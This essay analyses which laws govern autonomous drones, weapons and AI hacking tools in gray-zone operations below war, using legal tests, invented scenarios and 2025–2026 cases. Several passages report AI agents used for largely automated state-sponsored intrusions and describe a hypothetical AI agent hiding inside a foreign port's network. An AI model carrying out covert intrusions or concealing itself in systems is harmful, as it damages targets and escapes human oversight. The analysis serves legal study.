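# Autonomous systems in gray-zone conflict: which rules apply below the threshold of war

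## Gray-zone operations and the argument that no AI rules reach them

A gray-zone operation is a hostile act that one state commits against another, directly or through a proxy, and intends to keep below open war. Examples include coast guards pushing into disputed waters, hackers gaining lasting access to another country's networks, and drones crossing a border without firing. Uncrewed vehicles and AI-run hacking tools suit this kind of conflict because they put no crew at risk and leave nobody to capture. Most rules on military AI are written for armed conflict, and most rules on civilian AI exclude the military, so an autonomous operation in the gray zone may fall under neither. Whether it does depends on legal thresholds that don't closely match the everyday idea of war.

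### The term

Japan's Ministry of Defense was using the phrase by December 2010, when it reported in the *National Defense Program Guidelines for FY 2011 and Beyond* a growing number of "gray-zone" disputes, confrontations over territory, sovereignty and economic interests that stop short of war. The American military adopted the phrase about five years later. In March 2015 General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, told a House subcommittee that the gray zone involves ambiguity about the nature of the conflict, the parties to it and the validity of their legal claims (quoted in U.S. Army Special Operations Command, *Perceiving Gray Zone Indications*, 2016). A white paper that Votel's command issued in September 2015 describes gray-zone challenges as competitive interactions, among states and other actors, that "fall between the traditional war and peace duality" (excerpted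 in Maxwell, *Defining the Gray Zone Challenge*, 2015).

Some examples:

- Chinese government vessels entered the waters just outside Japan's territorial sea around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, on 333 days of 2020.
- A Chinese fishing boat rammed a Japanese coast guard cutter near the same islands in September 2010.
- Japanese media reported later that month that China had stopped exporting rare earths to Japan in retaliation for the captain's arrest. China denied it.
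- Chinese intelligence spent months inside US federal networks, in a breach that came to light in 2015, and copied the security clearance files of millions of people.

The first three come from Tokuchi's *The Gray Zone in the Definition of Gray-Zone Warfare* (2021), and the last from Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026).

The American definition has a drawback for legal purposes. It lists uncertainty about the legal framework as a feature of gray-zone challenges, so it selects cases where the law is unclear, and anyone who starts from it will find the law unclear in the gray zone. The Japanese usage is safer because it is based on conduct. Under either definition, the label is political. Tokuchi writes that "gray zone" is not a legal term and has no legal effects as such.

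### Remotely piloted, automated, autonomous

A person steers a remotely piloted system from a distance. An automated system follows steps that its makers fixed in advance, like a drone that flies a preset route and returns. An autonomous system works out some of its own steps from its sensor data or other inputs. Real machines mix all of these. A drone may fly and track a moving truck by itself but still depend on a person to choose the truck.

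Under the usual legal definition, set out by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a weapon is autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and it strikes when these match a general target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. A weapon that only navigates itself or locks on to a target a person has already chosen is not autonomous in this sense. The definition does not require AI. Landmines qualify, as do some of the ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The ICRC adds that almost all the autonomous weapons now in service have a human supervisor who can step in, and that militaries typically use them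 against objects such as missiles, radars and warships.

That pattern is starting to change in the war in Ukraine. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of New York Times reporting, cites Ukrainian officials and investigators who say operators programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. Near the end of the flight, its software was to pick the final target, probably propane tanks, from categories it had learned to recognize. The drone flew in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and had no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Until then, according to Meduza, both armies had used machine vision at scale only to finish an attack on a target that an operator had already chosen.

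*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) describes an attack that a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and the wreckage that the reporters photographed belonged to other drones from the attacks on the city. If the account is right, the drone narrowly meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the software chose the object to strike, though a person chose the place. It also missed, because it could not get around a building. Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. All of this happened in open war, where the law of armed conflict clearly applies. For the gray zone, it establishes that the hardware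 exists and is cheap, and a state could fly the same drone over a neighbor with which it is at peace.

Some hacking tools now run autonomous cyber operations, in which software chooses and carries out most of the steps of an intrusion or attack itself. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about thirty targets worldwide. Just Security put the automated share of that operation at 80 to 90 percent. A year later Google's threat analysts described an attack that Russian-speaking hackers ran with an AI system as the first fully automated cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Those tools gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces.

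By late 2026 such attacks were common enough to prompt official warnings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September but noted that the tools gave attackers no new abilities (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). In December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide but did not name who was behind them (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The attacker's identity matters here because an intrusion belongs in the gray zone only if a state is behind it. Of these cases, only the one Anthropic disclosed comes with a public finding that a state was responsible.

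### Which law applies when

Since 1949, the main legal test has been "armed conflict" rather than "war". The drafters of that year's Geneva Conventions chose the term because a state that attacks another can always claim to be conducting a police action or defending itself. The Conventions apply to declared war and to any other armed conflict between states, even if one side denies that a state of war exists. The ICRC's *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024) concludes that whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts, whatever the parties call it. No central authority rules on those facts. States classify their own operations, and the ICRC makes its own assessment.

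So a government cannot take an operation out of the law of armed conflict by calling it "gray zone". The UN Charter governs whether a state may resort to force at all, but whether the state did so lawfully does not affect which rules govern the fighting.

Several bodies of law can therefore apply to the same operation. Yang (2025) sorts them by branch in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, and the table gives a simplified version.

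| Layer | What it governs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Force between states, and self-defense against an armed attack | Always, between states |
| International humanitarian law (IHL) | How parties to a conflict fight, and with which weapons | Mostly once an armed conflict exists |
| Human rights law | What a state may do to individuals, including when its agents may kill | In peace and in armed conflict; its reach abroad is in dispute |
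| Sovereignty rules | Intrusion into another state's territory and meddling in its affairs | Always, between states; their detail in cyberspace is in dispute |
| AI-specific rules | Military AI on one side, civilian AI on the other | Wherever the scope clause of each text says |

Yang adds arms control, the law of the sea, and the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state must answer for a breach.

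In practice the layers overlap, and allies operating in the same waters could rely on different legal theories. Tokuchi thinks that if Chinese vessels pressed harder around the Senkakus and Japan asked the United States for help, Washington might justify any force it used as collective self-defense, while Tokyo would treat its own response as law enforcement. Under international law, the Japanese response might count as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law.

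### The gap argument

The worry about autonomous systems in the gray zone comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Many gray-zone operations are not part of an armed conflict.
2. The general law that applies outside armed conflict does not limit autonomy.
3. Military AI rules apply only in armed conflict.
4. Civil AI rules exclude military and security use.

So neither set of AI rules binds such operations.

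That conclusion already follows from premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 2 makes it alarming. If the ordinary law of peacetime restrained autonomous systems well enough, the absence of special AI rules would matter little in practice. If premise 2 also holds, a state that keeps its operation below the threshold of armed conflict may automate as much of it as it likes.

Premise 2 is also ambiguous. If it means that no peacetime rule mentions autonomy, it is nearly true but proves little. IHL does not mention autonomous weapons either, yet the ICRC holds that its general rules strictly constrain them, because commanders must be able to judge in advance whether every strike the system might make would be lawful. The argument works only if peacetime law lacks such indirect constraints too, which is a much stronger claim and has to be checked for each body of law. The ban on entering foreign airspace,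 for instance, is the same for drones with and without a pilot, so it gives a state no reason to keep a human in charge. A rule that allows killing only when strictly necessary to protect life may differ, since somebody or something has to judge the necessity.

Premise 3 has some support in how specialists have divided up the subject, but it is too simple as stated. The ICRC expressly leaves aside the use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement and the limits that human rights law would place on them. But it also notes that nearly all weapons treaties contain duties that hold at all times, such as the ban on stockpiling anti-personnel mines. Since mines are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, states in the mine treaty are already bound by a peacetime rule about one kind of autonomous weapon. Nobody would call it an AI rule, but it shows that a treaty on autonomous weapons could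 apply in peacetime if its drafters wanted that.

Premise 4 depends on who carries out the operation. Coast guards, police units and private contractors do much gray-zone work, and whether an exclusion for "military" or "national security" use covers them depends on its wording. The "many" in premise 1 is also unspecified. Planners who mean to stay below armed conflict can misjudge, particularly when a machine makes some of the choices.

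### Three test operations

Three invented operations give the premises something definite to work on.

**(a) The swarm.** At night a state sends thirty small unarmed drones over the border to map a neighbor's power stations. Nobody steers them. Their software divides the area among the drones, selects which transformers to photograph and changes course when a radar switches on. The drones complete the map and return without damaging anything.

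**(b) The vessel.** An armed uncrewed boat patrols the high seas, outside any state's territorial waters, under orders to stop smuggling. Its software flags a speedboat as a suspected smuggler because its speed, heading and hull shape match a profile. The patrol boat opens fire without human approval, and the speedboat sinks with its crew.

**(c) The port agent.** An AI agent breaks into the network that controls the cranes and gates of a foreign port. It finds its own way in, then hides and waits, and has changed nothing so far. It resembles what Just Security calls an agentic implant, a small AI model on a compromised machine that makes tactical decisions there without outside guidance.

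Only the vessel is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because only the vessel applies force. The swarm and the port agent choose what to look at and where to go, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover either, even if it applied in peacetime. The port agent is the hardest of the three to classify, because port engineers who find it will have trouble telling whether it is there to spy or to stop the cranes, and its operators may not have decided yet.

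## When force between states becomes an armed conflict

Common Article 2, so called because it appears word for word in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets the legal test for hostilities between two states. It covers declared war, armed conflict and occupation, even if nobody resists the occupation. States hardly ever declare war now, and few gray-zone operations amount to occupation, so most cases depend on the meaning of "armed conflict", which the Conventions don't define.

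The definition of armed conflict that most courts and governments use comes from the 1995 Tadić case, in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that an armed conflict exists whenever there is a "resort to armed force between ...". The judges did not need this definition to decide the case, but it became one of the most authoritative statements in the field, as Cullen notes in *The characterization of remote warfare under international humanitarian law*. The definition sets a higher threshold for conflicts involving armed groups.

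According to the ICRC, a one-sided attack is enough to start an armed conflict between states, even if the state under attack does not shoot back. Any organ of a state can start the conflict, and so can an armed group if a state both arms it and helps plan its operations. Private citizens acting on their own cannot. The act has to be hostile, so force that a state uses by mistake does not count. A state that bombs a militia in a neighboring country starts an international armed conflict with that country, even if the strike hits only the militia, unless the neighbor gave permission.

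### What the threshold changes

The table follows the account in Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela*, somewhat simplified.

| | Outside armed conflict | In a conflict between states |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a state may kill | Only a person who poses an immediate threat of death or grievous injury, and only when necessary | Members of the enemy's armed forces, because of their status; civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities |
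| What captives are | Criminal suspects | Prisoners of war, if they are soldiers; civilians become "protected persons" with their own set of rights |
| What an unlawful killing is | Murder, or an extrajudicial killing under human rights law | Possibly a war crime as well |

The first row matters most for autonomous weapons. A sensor profile can serve as a proxy for status, at least with a warship or a radar, because an enemy warship is a lawful target in an armed conflict whatever it is doing. It is much harder to see how a profile could show that a particular person is about to kill someone. So the same weapon may be usable in an armed conflict but nearly unusable below that threshold.

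The second and third rows have the opposite effect, since they add protections and penalties. A low threshold therefore protects captives and civilians sooner but also exposes soldiers to lawful attack sooner. Much of the argument over where to set the threshold depends on which effect concerns a lawyer more.

### How much force it takes

The ICRC holds that there is no minimum level of force for an armed conflict between states. Under its 1952 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, edited by Jean Pictet, the length of the fighting and the number of dead are irrelevant. Lawyers have called this the "first shot" theory ever since. Just Security's *Is the United States (Still) at War?* (2026) traces the same position through the ICRC's 2025 commentary and the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which covers hostile action between two armed forces "regardless of the duration, intensity,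 or scope of the fighting".

Armed conflict between states has no intensity threshold mainly because a threshold would leave some people unprotected. For example, one state's navy might seize two sailors from another in a quarrel over a reef, with no fighting afterwards. If a conflict required intense fighting, the sailors would have no claim to prisoner-of-war status. The legal scholar Jelena Pejic makes this argument and regards the absence of a threshold as part of the protection that the drafters built into the treaties.

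The rival view comes from the International Law Association (2010), a learned society whose committee on the use of force surveyed how states and courts use the term "armed conflict". It found that every armed conflict involves organized armed groups and fighting of some intensity. On this view, border clashes and naval incidents usually fall short because states do not treat them as armed conflicts. A single strike that draws no response also falls short, however destructive, because intense fighting requires both sides to take part.

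Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026), in *Beginning of International Armed Conflict in the Case of Targeted Killing*, criticize both positions. The International Law Association recognized the protection problem and suggested that IHL could apply to military operations even without an armed conflict. Askary and Hosseinnejad find this confusing, with some reason, since people usually ask whether a conflict exists in order to learn whether IHL applies. But they also doubt the first-shot position, citing the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. If the strike started a conflict between the United States and Iran, it also triggered the rules under which generals are lawful targets, and other states could read this as permission to kill foreign officers anywhere. They propose that killing a state's soldiers in a third state should not start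 a conflict with the soldiers' own state unless the attacker also intervenes in that state's territory. In their view, the Soleimani strike started a conflict between the United States and Iraq instead.

Askary and Hosseinnejad describe a compromise suggested by the military lawyer Terry Gill. The protective rules would apply to small incidents, but without the full permission to kill that comes with armed conflict. Each side would have to send prisoners home as soon as the incident ended. It could fire only at people and objects directly involved, only if they threatened death or serious injury, and only if no measure short of force would work. Askary and Hosseinnejad object that this would limit the response but not the first strike, because there is no earlier act against which to measure the force of an unprovoked attack.

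The no-minimum view has the stronger support, from the Tadić formula, the ICRC and the United States. The intensity view rests on the fact that governments rarely describe a skirmish as an armed conflict. The choice between them determines how much premise 1 of the gap argument covers. If the ICRC is right, gray-zone operations between states fall outside armed conflict only if they use no hostile force. If the International Law Association is right, single strikes and short clashes also fall outside, and those are most of what people fear from armed drones. But under the Association's own fallback, IHL would govern the strike anyway, which closes part of the gap.

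### A raid under the name of law enforcement

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked targets in Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. The operation took less than half an hour. Venezuelan officials counted at least 80 civilians and soldiers killed.

The US government presented all this as law enforcement. Ambassador Mike Waltz told the Security Council that it was "a law enforcement operation in furtherance of lawful indictments", as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro’s Capture Was Not a Legal “Law Enforcement Operation”* (2026) reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the bombing was meant to protect the people who carried out the arrest warrant. Calling it law enforcement also let the administration argue that it did not need permission from Congress, according to Axios' *Is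 the U.S. at war with Venezuela?* (2026).

Michael Schmitt, a former Air Force lawyer and professor emeritus at the US Naval War College, said that "as a matter of law, we are now at war with Venezuela" (quoted in FOX 29's *Can the U.S. 'run' Venezuela?*). Just Security's January analysis found that the operation crossed any conceivable threshold for an international armed conflict, so the dispute over how intense the fighting must be made no difference. The legal consequences applied whether or not Washington wanted them. Venezuelan forces could lawfully target American forces, and Flores and Venezuelans living in the United States became protected persons. Maduro was arguably a prisoner of war because he commanded the armed forces. An American court had ruled in 1992 that Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom US troops had seized, was a prisoner of war.

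The best counterargument rests on consent. Kontorovich (2026), in *Was Trump’s Maduro Operation Illegal?*, points out that an intervention does not violate a state's sovereignty if its government agrees to it, and that Washington recognized Maduro's rival Edmundo González. He is discussing whether the raid was lawful, but according to the ICRC, valid consent would also mean there was no armed conflict. The reply in Just Security is that only a government in effective control of the country can consent, and González did not control any of it.

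Accepting the law enforcement label would not have helped the United States much either. A state may not make arrests on another state's territory without its permission, and police may use deadly force only against an immediate threat. Bombing barracks to keep soldiers from interfering fails that test. A state that sincerely calls its operation law enforcement accepts stricter rules on killing than those that apply in armed conflict.

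Governments cannot avoid or end an armed conflict by announcement. A conflict lasts until the "general close of military operations," which requires stability as well as a halt in fighting. According to Just Security's account of how wars end, the Venezuelan conflict is over, since the US embassy reopened in March and a return to fighting looks very unlikely. In Iran, the United States and Israel struck in June 2025, a ceasefire followed, and the United States attacked again on February 28, 2026. The State Department argued that the June conflict had never ended, because all sides had continued to plan for more fighting. If that is right, any spy flight or network intrusion that either side directed at the other during those eight months took place inside an armed conflict, even if it looked like gray-zone activity.

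### The drones over Poland

On the night of September 9 to 10, 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, drones flew into Poland, many of them directly from Belarus. According to the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025), Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that there had been 19 airspace violations and that the military had confirmed three drones shot down, the last at 6:45 a.m. In *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace* (2025), Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said the Polish and NATO air forces had assessed that the drones entered deliberately. He also said that Dutch, Italian and German forces had helped Poland, and that there was property damage but nobody was hurt.

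Later counts differ. Tusk eventually spoke of 21 drones, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, while Fordoński (2026), in *Armed attack under Article 5*, gives a figure of up to 30. Russia denied targeting Poland. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Belarusian general said the drones had gone off course.

Poland handed the Russian embassy a protest note, wrote to the UN Security Council and requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member may do when it feels threatened. It did not claim an armed attack under Article 5. Tusk said there was no reason to claim "that we are in a state of war". Under common Article 2, his statement does not determine whether there was an armed conflict, so the entry, the interception and the damage each need to be assessed.

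Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* gives the most direct guidance. It deals with drones that crossed into Latvia and Estonia in 2026, probably because Russia had interfered with their navigation. It concludes that sending drones into a neighbor's airspace to cause harm would start an armed conflict, but that entry without tangible harm would not, even if deliberate. The drones over Poland carried no explosives. Sikorski called them "all duds" and took this to mean that Russia wanted to test NATO without starting a war. Völkerrechtsblog's *Testing NATO’s Resolve* (2025) argues that the presence of armed drones alone amounts at least to a threat of force under the UN Charter, while unarmed ones only violate sovereignty. Even a breach of the Charter would not automatically create an armed conflict.

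Interception is the hard case. Polish and Dutch pilots deliberately destroyed what Poland said were Russian military drones. The ICRC counts "neutralizing enemy military personnel or assets" among the acts that show an international armed conflict, and it requires no minimum level of violence. On a strict reading, Russia was therefore in an armed conflict with two NATO members, probably for a few hours, and the defenders used force first. Fordoński's argument also suggests there was an armed conflict, because he thinks the allies were exercising collective self-defense without invoking it, and self-defense presupposes an attack by the other side.

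The alternative is to treat the shooting as airspace policing. A state may use force to keep intruders out of its own territory, as the Baltic analysis in Just Security accepts, and on this reading Poland did only that. Poland, Russia and NATO all behaved as though no conflict had begun. But anyone who takes this view must explain why the "law enforcement" argument should work for Poland when it failed for the United States. The most likely reason is that Poland acted over its own territory, where it has police powers, while the United States acted in Caracas, where it had none. Airspace policing seems the better reading, though someone who strictly holds that the first shot between states starts an armed conflict has no obvious reason to accept it.

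The damage that got the most attention was to a house near Lublin, and debris from a NATO interceptor probably caused it. Harm that the defenders did to their own side is not Russian force against Poland. If a Russian drone had wrecked the house, the question would have been whether Russia intended the harm.

The closest parallel in 2026 was more serious because it involved missiles. On November 20, during another attack on Ukraine, two missiles and a drone came down in Poland, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026). A Polish governor instead reported one cruise missile and two jet-powered drones (in Popa (2026), *Consiliul NATO caută măsuri concrete după incursiunea unei rachete*). Tusk called it a deliberate provocation, and the Kremlin denied responsibility. On the view that an armed conflict requires no minimum level of force, one began that day if Russia aimed armed missiles at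 Polish territory, but not if they went astray. Poland blamed Russia but two days later had not even invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty (Kommersant (2026), *Польша не задействовала статью 4 Устава НАТО после прилета ракет и дрона*). Kommersant also relayed a report that the NATO secretary general's office had urged members to use Article 4 sparingly so that it would not lose its meaning. Because of such pressures, a government's silence is poor evidence that no armed conflict exists.

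### Force against machines and networks

The Tadić formula does not require human casualties. The ICRC lists assets alongside personnel, and Just Security treats force against an object as force between states if the attacker chose the object because of its link to the other state, such as a merchant ship's flag. So on the view that no minimum intensity is required, a state that shoots down another state's drone over the high seas, where it has no airspace to police, starts an armed conflict even though nobody was on board. Under the International Law Association's test it would not, because the loss of one drone counts for almost nothing on any measure of intensity.

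The first-shot theory looks weakest when the only loss is a drone. Pejic's argument was about captured soldiers, and a wrecked drone leaves nobody to capture. Yet the theory would still make soldiers on both sides lawful targets. Its defenders can answer that the next shot may hit people, and that the rules should be in force by then. Gill's compromise fits this case rather well because it would limit any further force to things that endanger someone.

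Cyber operations raise the opposite problem, since the harm may be serious and yet leave no physical trace. A related dispute gives some idea of the range of opinion. Within an armed conflict, the rules on sparing civilians bind chiefly in "attacks", and Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) sorts the views on which cyber operations qualify:

- Operations likely to injure people or damage objects count. Every expert behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, the best-known study of international law in cyberspace, agreed on this.
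- Operations that disable a system so badly that someone has to replace physical parts count too, according to most of those experts.
- A minority would include any operation that stops the target from working.
- Several states now go further and include the destruction of data.

Whether an operation is an attack within a conflict is a separate question from whether it can start one, so the first can only serve as an analogy for the second. The analogy suggests that nearly everyone would count an intrusion that wrecks a port's cranes as armed force, but that opinion would split over one that only freezes them. The ICRC's description of hostile action also includes "hampering" another state's military operations, which does not obviously require damage. A state that blinded its neighbor's air defenses through their software might fit that description. Spying would not count as armed force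 under any of these views.

### The swarm

The drones in operation (a) photographed a neighbor's transformers without breaking or disabling anything. This is plainly not an armed conflict on the intensity view. It is not one on the no-minimum view either, because that view still requires armed force, and under the Baltic analysis entry alone is not enough.

The ICRC also mentions "using" another state's territory without its consent, but this does not seem to cover a swarm that only maps the territory from its airspace. The word appears next to "controlling" in a passage about military operations and other hostile action. If it covered every unauthorized flight, every unauthorized spy flight would have started an armed conflict. The case for including the swarm is stronger if its photographs are for choosing targets for a strike next week, but until the strike happens there has been only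 preparation, not force.

Premise 1 of the gap argument therefore holds for the swarm, but only narrowly. The drones in the example respond to a radar by turning away. If their software jammed the radar instead, that would hamper the neighbor's air defense, and the classification could change mid-flight without any person deciding on it.

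## When violence by armed groups becomes an armed conflict

Many gray-zone operations involve an armed group, such as a foreign-backed militia or a gang that moves drugs by sea, instead of a second state. The first-shot theory does not extend to these operations. Violence between a state and a group, or between two groups, becomes an armed conflict only when it is intense enough and the group is organized enough. Lawyers call such a conflict non-international, even if the fighting crosses borders.

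Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions sets the basic rule for "armed conflict not of an international character". It requires each party to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting or has stopped, and it bans murder, torture and hostage-taking. It does not define when such a conflict begins. Radin and Coats explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* (2016) that this vagueness suited many governments at the time. They did not want to lend legitimacy to rebels or let international rules into their internal affairs, and they could more easily deny that a conflict existed. The vagueness also suited people who wanted to protect as many victims as possible, since they could read the article broadly.

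### Intensity and organization

The 1995 Tadić decision provided a working test for when common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions applies. Under the decision, an armed conflict exists when states use armed force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups. Later judgments of the same tribunal drew two criteria from this test, the intensity of the violence and the organization of the groups, and used them to distinguish armed conflict from banditry, short-lived insurrections and terrorism. The US Defense Department's law of war manual uses the same two criteria.

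For intensity, the tribunal's 2008 judgment in the Boškoski case, about fighting in Macedonia, collected the factors that earlier judges had weighed. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* quotes the full list, which comes to roughly this:

- how serious the attacks are, and whether clashes are increasing
- how far the fighting has spread and how long it has lasted
- the weapons in use, particularly heavy ones such as tanks
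- deaths, destruction, and the number of civilians who have fled
- the troops deployed, and any front lines, sieges, road closures or occupied towns
- ceasefire agreements, and any attention from the UN Security Council

None of these is required. Judges look at the violence of both sides together and ask whether it is isolated or belongs to a protracted campaign in which both sides take part.

Lawyers disagree about whether one short, very violent battle can amount to an armed conflict. In a 1997 case from Argentina, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights emphasized how grave the fighting was. In its early decisions, the International Criminal Court instead considered whether the group was able to plan and carry out military operations over a long period. The difference matters for autonomous weapons because a large swarm could do a month's damage in one night.

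For organization, the Boškoski judgment gives five signs:

- a command structure
- the ability to carry out operations in an organized way
- logistics, such as a supply of weapons and recruits
- enough discipline to carry out the basic duties of IHL
- the ability to speak with one voice

These factors, too, are only evidence. In the Haradinaj case, decided the same year, the judges used a more military list that includes a headquarters, control of territory, training and troop movements. They said the parties must be able to "confront each other with military means".

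Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty, has a higher threshold than Common Article 3. It covers only fighting between a state's armed forces and a group that has a responsible command and controls enough territory to mount sustained military operations and apply the treaty's rules. It does not cover fighting between armed groups, or any conflict in a state that has not ratified it, which in 2016 included the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Syria. Common Article 3 does not require control of territory, so its threshold separates peacetime from armed conflict.

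Once violence crosses the threshold of armed conflict, a state may target members of the organized group because of their membership. Captured members do not become prisoners of war, and the state may still prosecute them for fighting. Below the threshold, the state may kill only under the law-enforcement standard.

### Five people and a swarm

Radin and Coats, who worked at the US Naval War College, asked what happens to the two criteria when armed groups acquire autonomous weapons. In 2016 only a few states could develop such weapons, but they expected armed groups to combine cheap parts, such as 3D-printed drones and swarm software. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had a computer worth a few hundred dollars, which suggests they were right about the cost.

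Machines can then replace people. Drones can scout, guard a roadblock or keep people out of an area, and programming can do part of the work of coordinating them. They need no food, pay or barracks. A group that relies on them can therefore do without many of its fighters and perhaps whole tiers of command. Radin and Coats don't think this in itself affects the classification, since a simpler group can still obey the law and may even find it easier.

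The intensity criterion is also unchanged, though a small group now reaches the required level of violence more easily. The organization criterion is harder to apply. Courts could once treat intense violence as a sign of organization, because they could assume that only a coordinated body of people could cause it, but that inference fails with autonomous weapons.

Radin and Coats test this on a group of five. To fill in the details, suppose that five people in a rented workshop build four hundred armed drones and, over three months, use them to attack barracks and police stations across a province. The attacks kill two hundred people, thousands flee and the army moves in. The violence plainly meets the intensity criterion. The group also shows all five Boškoski signs in a trivial way, because one member gives the orders, supplies come from the workshop, and five people who agree can easily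 keep discipline and speak with one voice. It does much worse on the Haradinaj list, since it has no territory, recruits or troops to move.

Radin and Coats leave open whether this case is an armed conflict. In favor, they note that the intensity criterion is meant to identify violence that ordinary policing cannot handle, and this violence qualifies whatever the size of the group. Against, common Article 3 refers to "parties", which suggests collective bodies, and its drafters probably did not have five people in mind. Also, if five people are enough, the organization criterion excludes almost no one.

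The second answer seems better, partly because the state would gain so little from the first. The usual reason for moving to wartime rules is that police methods don't work against an army. Here most of the force is machines, and a state may shoot down an attacking drone under any body of law because nobody is on board. Wartime rules would mainly add permission to kill the five people when they pose no immediate threat, for instance by bombing the workshop at night, even though police could still arrest them.

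Now suppose the same group switches to drones that it cannot recall or update, which stay in an area for weeks and attack any vehicle that fits a general profile. When the drones take off, only army trucks are using the road. A week later the army has left and ambulances are using the road, but the drones keep attacking.

Radin and Coats say that a pervasive loss of control could keep a group from counting as organized, as could a drastic cut in its size. Loss of control looks like the more serious of the two, because they treat most signs of organization only as evidence but argue that a group must be structurally able to comply with IHL, whether or not it does. Additional Protocol II makes this requirement explicit, and common Article 3 implies it by binding each party to its rules. A small group can have that ability, but a group that cannot control its weapons after launch may lack it,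 whatever its size. The lack of control would have to be pervasive, though. An organized group that misuses a few such weapons has broken the law but is still organized.

This argument has some problems. The Boškoski judgment requires leaders to have some control over their members, and the argument goes further by requiring control over weapons. A group that can decide not to launch also keeps some ability to comply with the law of war. The FARC guerrillas in Colombia laid large numbers of landmines, which nobody steers either, and remained an organized armed group. So the argument probably works only for a group that relies so heavily on uncontrolled weapons that it has no lawful way left to fight. The result would also be perverse, because the most reckless groups would escape the law of war crimes, though they would still face ordinary murder charges.

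Radin and Coats suggest that if machines mostly fight other machines, a clash may destroy a great deal of equipment and kill hardly anyone. Judges have never ranked the factors for assessing intensity, so it is unclear how much wrecked drones should count. If they count as much as casualties, a battle between swarms could start an armed conflict in which people can be targeted for belonging to a group. If they count for less, a large battle may stay below the threshold. Giving them less weight fits better with IHL's purpose of limiting human suffering.

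### The strikes on alleged drug boats

On September 2, 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs. Eleven people were aboard, and a second strike killed two who had survived the first. The attack began a campaign in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The most recent strike, on December 5, 2026, killed two people, bringing the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The Hill, a Washington newspaper, counts at least 74 strikes, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026).

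To justify killing suspected drug smugglers in military strikes on their boats, the US administration told Congress that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels. The US Coast Guard normally stops and searches such boats and detains their crews, and it still does so alongside the strikes. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law, describes the administration's claim. The notices to Congress call the cartels "non-state armed groups" and the smugglers "unlawful combatants", but do not name the cartels or the smugglers. The notices base the claim of armed conflict on "the cumulative effects" of the cartels' hostile acts against the United States and friendly nations. At the Security Council, the US delegate added that the cartels are armed and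 well organized and have "extensive paramilitary capabilities".

The administration's own intelligence agencies have weakened its case that the targeted groups are organized enough to be parties to an armed conflict. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council assessed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang on the US list of terrorist organizations, is decentralized and works in loosely organized cells. In its analysis of the strikes, Just Security concludes that nearly all the targeted groups are organized for crime, not military operations. Some gangs come closer to the threshold, such as those in Haiti that hold much of the capital. Just Security also accepts that a few groups on the reported list of 24, such as the ELN guerrillas in Colombia, may qualify. But the ELN is fighting Colombia, which does not automatically put it in an armed conflict with the United States. Washington might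 have said it was helping Colombia in that war, but Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, accused US officials of murder.

The intensity claim is weaker still, because the Boškoski factors measure fighting, and smuggling is a crime but not an attack. A long series of drug shipments can cause many overdose deaths without a single clash between armed forces. Using the phrase "cumulative effects" obscures this by treating the shipments as hostile acts.

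An armed conflict requires both sides to take part in the hostilities, and in Just Security's analysis the military violence came entirely from the American side. On that account, the strikes are not evidence of intensity, even though they have gone on for fifteen months, killed about 250 people and involved heavy weapons, and the US Navy sent an aircraft carrier to the region. Without the requirement, a state could kill people in breach of the peacetime rules until it had killed so many that the wartime rules applied.

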